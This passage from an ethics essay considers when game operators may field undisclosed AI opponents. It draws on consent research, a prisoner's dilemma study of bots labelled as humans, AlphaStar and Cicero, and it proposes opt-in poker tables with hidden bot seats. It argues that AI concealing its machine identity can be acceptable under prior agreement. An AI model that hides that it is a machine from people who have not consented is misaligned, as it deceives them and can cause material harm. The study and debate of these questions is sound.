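In a clinical study, telling patients that researchers were withholding details of its purpose had no substantial effect on enrolment. Researchers have since used authorised deception. For example, in *Mental Training for Better Achievement*, an experiment at the University of Tübingen, volunteers knew that they might not be fully informed, and the researchers misled some of them about whether their training was the effective kind.

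People don't agree about which deceptions are acceptable. In the interviews for *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, only one participant, a psychiatrist, thought deception in research intrinsically unethical, but no proposed strategy won general support. Wendler cites a study that used what looks like a minor deception, hiding its focus on alcohol behind questions about general health. A third of its subjects were upset when they learned the truth, and a third of those, or roughly one in nine of all subjects, would not take part in such research again.

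Miller and colleagues say that if a warning does reduce enrolment, the people who stay away evidently don't wish to be deceived, which casts doubt on deceiving them without a warning. The same argument applies to a poker operator that fears an honest notice would drive customers away.

### Bots labelled as people, and people labelled as bots

A stronger case for hiding an AI is that people might do better if they don't know about it. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or betray. In a typical version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Betrayal is tempting in any single round,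 but two players who keep cooperating both do well over many rounds.

The researchers recruited 698 people online, and each played at least 50 rounds. Half played a person and half played a program called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives an occasional betrayal and punishes persistent ones. The labels were true for some and false for others:

| Actual partner | Described as human | Described as a bot |
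|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Bot | 160 people | 188 people |

People cooperated in 46 per cent of their decisions with bots and 41 per cent with humans, whatever the partner was labelled. The bots did better mainly because cooperation between humans declined over the game. But labelling a partner a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. Bots did better than real humans when they were presented as human. When they were identified as bots, they did worse until late in the game, when they drew level.

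The label made no clear difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whether or not the partner had cooperated. Fifty rounds of experience didn't remove the prejudice. The researchers told another 190 people, who knew they were playing a bot, that they would probably do better if they treated it like a human, but the message didn't seem to change how they played. The program predates modern chatbots, but a 2026 PsyPost headline about research with conversational models, *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, suggests that the problem remains.

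Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that the people who interact with machines must decide whether the machines may hide that they are machines. A bot can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so they suggest that people agree in advance on a policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances. They compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, but admit that hiding a bot is harder to justify because it may conflict with respect and dignity.

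An agreed policy could mean that most people approve of hidden bots, or that each person decides for himself beforehand. Most people's approval doesn't count as consent from Dev, who doesn't approve, because other people can't waive his rights. Deciding individually, as the StarCraft players did, can produce valid consent. Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist who commented on the experiment in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*, thinks people should also be able to find out afterwards.

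The reason for accepting concealment in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't carry over to poker. In the prisoner's dilemma, people who cooperated more also earned more, so someone who didn't know her partner was a bot could end up richer. *The Ethics of AI in Games* (Melhart, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) points out that the argument that openness might hurt the user assumes a benevolent system. A poker bot is designed to win Ana's money. If not knowing makes her play worse against it, the bot's owner gains what she loses. She might still agree not to know, perhaps because she wants quick games or likes the puzzle, but she couldn't expect to make more money that way.

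### How long the agreement lasts and whom it covers

Suppose Ana opts in on Monday and meets AlphaStar on Friday. Her agreement covers that match even though nobody asked her again. Standing permissions like this are common. If she gives a neighbour a key to water her plants all summer, he doesn't have to ask before each visit, but he can't use the key to hold a party.

AlphaStar's players had agreed to a limited research test with stated restrictions. If Blizzard had left the setting switched on and used it three years later to admit a commercial bot that chatted with its opponents, their original consent wouldn't have covered it. Blizzard did warn that the plans might change, but such a warning covers only adjustments to the test, not a different use of the players. Ana might also forget that she had opted in. Her consent would then be doubtful on an awareness-first theory, but an operator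 can easily avoid this problem with an occasional reminder.

Ana could easily withdraw, since she could opt out and keep playing ranked matches against people. If she left in the middle of a match, she would lose it, but that is true against any opponent. Withdrawing was harder in Diplomacy, where a player who wanted to avoid Cicero would have had to abandon her allies.

The agreement doesn't bind anyone who refused. AlphaStar never played them, though it could affect them slightly. If it beat Ana, who opted in, Dev might face her next and find her a little better than her lowered rating suggested. Dev has no right to prevent that, just as he can't object to Ana practising against a computer at home. But in a tournament with a shared prize fund, software can deprive Dev of a prize without ever playing him, so everyone who enters has to agree. The same applies at a six-seat poker table, where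 five willing players can't admit a bot on behalf of the sixth.

### From ranking points to money

A loss of ranking points is partly self-correcting, unlike a loss of $100. If Ana loses points to AlphaStar, her next opponents will be slightly weaker, and she will tend to win the points back.

DeepMind also took nothing from the people AlphaStar defeated. It wanted AlphaStar to rank high, but every result gave it useful data. A poker operator that runs a house bot earns money from Ana's mistakes, so she needs to know more before she agrees. Brent Mittelstadt, who studies the ethics of AI, told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hopes for a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever material or psychological harm could result. Losing money at poker is a material harm.

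Taken strictly, this would rule out any poker table with unidentified software. But people can usually waive a right to know, as patients do when they ask not to hear a genetic test result. Ana can still waive hers when money is at stake, but the site must first tell her what she could lose by not knowing. Wendler's second condition suggests that the site may hide which seat is software, but not the financial risk.

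### A poker site with opt-in mixed tables

A site could put this into practice by keeping its mixed tables separate from its tables for people only. Customers would see only the latter until they chose otherwise. Before her first mixed game, Ana would read one short screen and press a button. The screen would tell her:

- how many seats software may hold, for example at most two of six, and how many it holds on average at her stakes
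- how much the software wins, and who keeps the money
- that it sees only its own cards, does not share information with other software, and does not use records of her past play
- that the site will not identify it during play, but will do so when she leaves.

The site should express the software's win rate as a cost to each customer. If software fills one seat and wins an average of $5 per 100 hands from the table's five customers, and they play equally well, each loses $1 to it per 100 hands. An evening of 300 hands then costs Ana $3 on top of the rake. With two such seats and four customers, each customer loses $2.50 per 100 hands, or $7.50 for the evening. She can weigh that against quicker games, just as she weighs the rake.

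If Ana asks during play whether seat three is software, the site should reply that she agreed not to be told and that she may leave. When she leaves, her hand history should identify the software, as Dignum suggests. The site could give every player a new nickname each session so that this disclosure doesn't reveal the bot's seat the next day. An outside auditor would have to check the figures, since Ana can't verify them from her own results.

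Such tables might still be illegal in some places. They could satisfy Britain's rule on house bots, but probably not the European Commission's reading of the AI Act. The Act's exemption for scientific research wouldn't cover a commercial poker room.

The design would meet the common knowledge condition about as well as ordinary poker does, since everyone at the table would have read the same terms and would know that the others had too. A general notice that includes figures would meet the disclosure condition, and Ana would choose to go without an individual notice until she left. The design wouldn't ensure comparable capability, because a good poker program would beat most customers. But if players only need to know about the gap, as the matches against Libratus and Pluribus suggest, the published win rate is enough.

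Freedom to exit would depend on the site's other tables. Ana could leave a mixed table after any hand, as in any cash game. But if the site let its people-only tables stand empty, or charged more rake at them, she might opt in just to get a game. The StarCraft players could refuse AlphaStar and lose nothing. To offer the same choice, a poker site would have to keep enough people-only tables running at the same stakes and rake.
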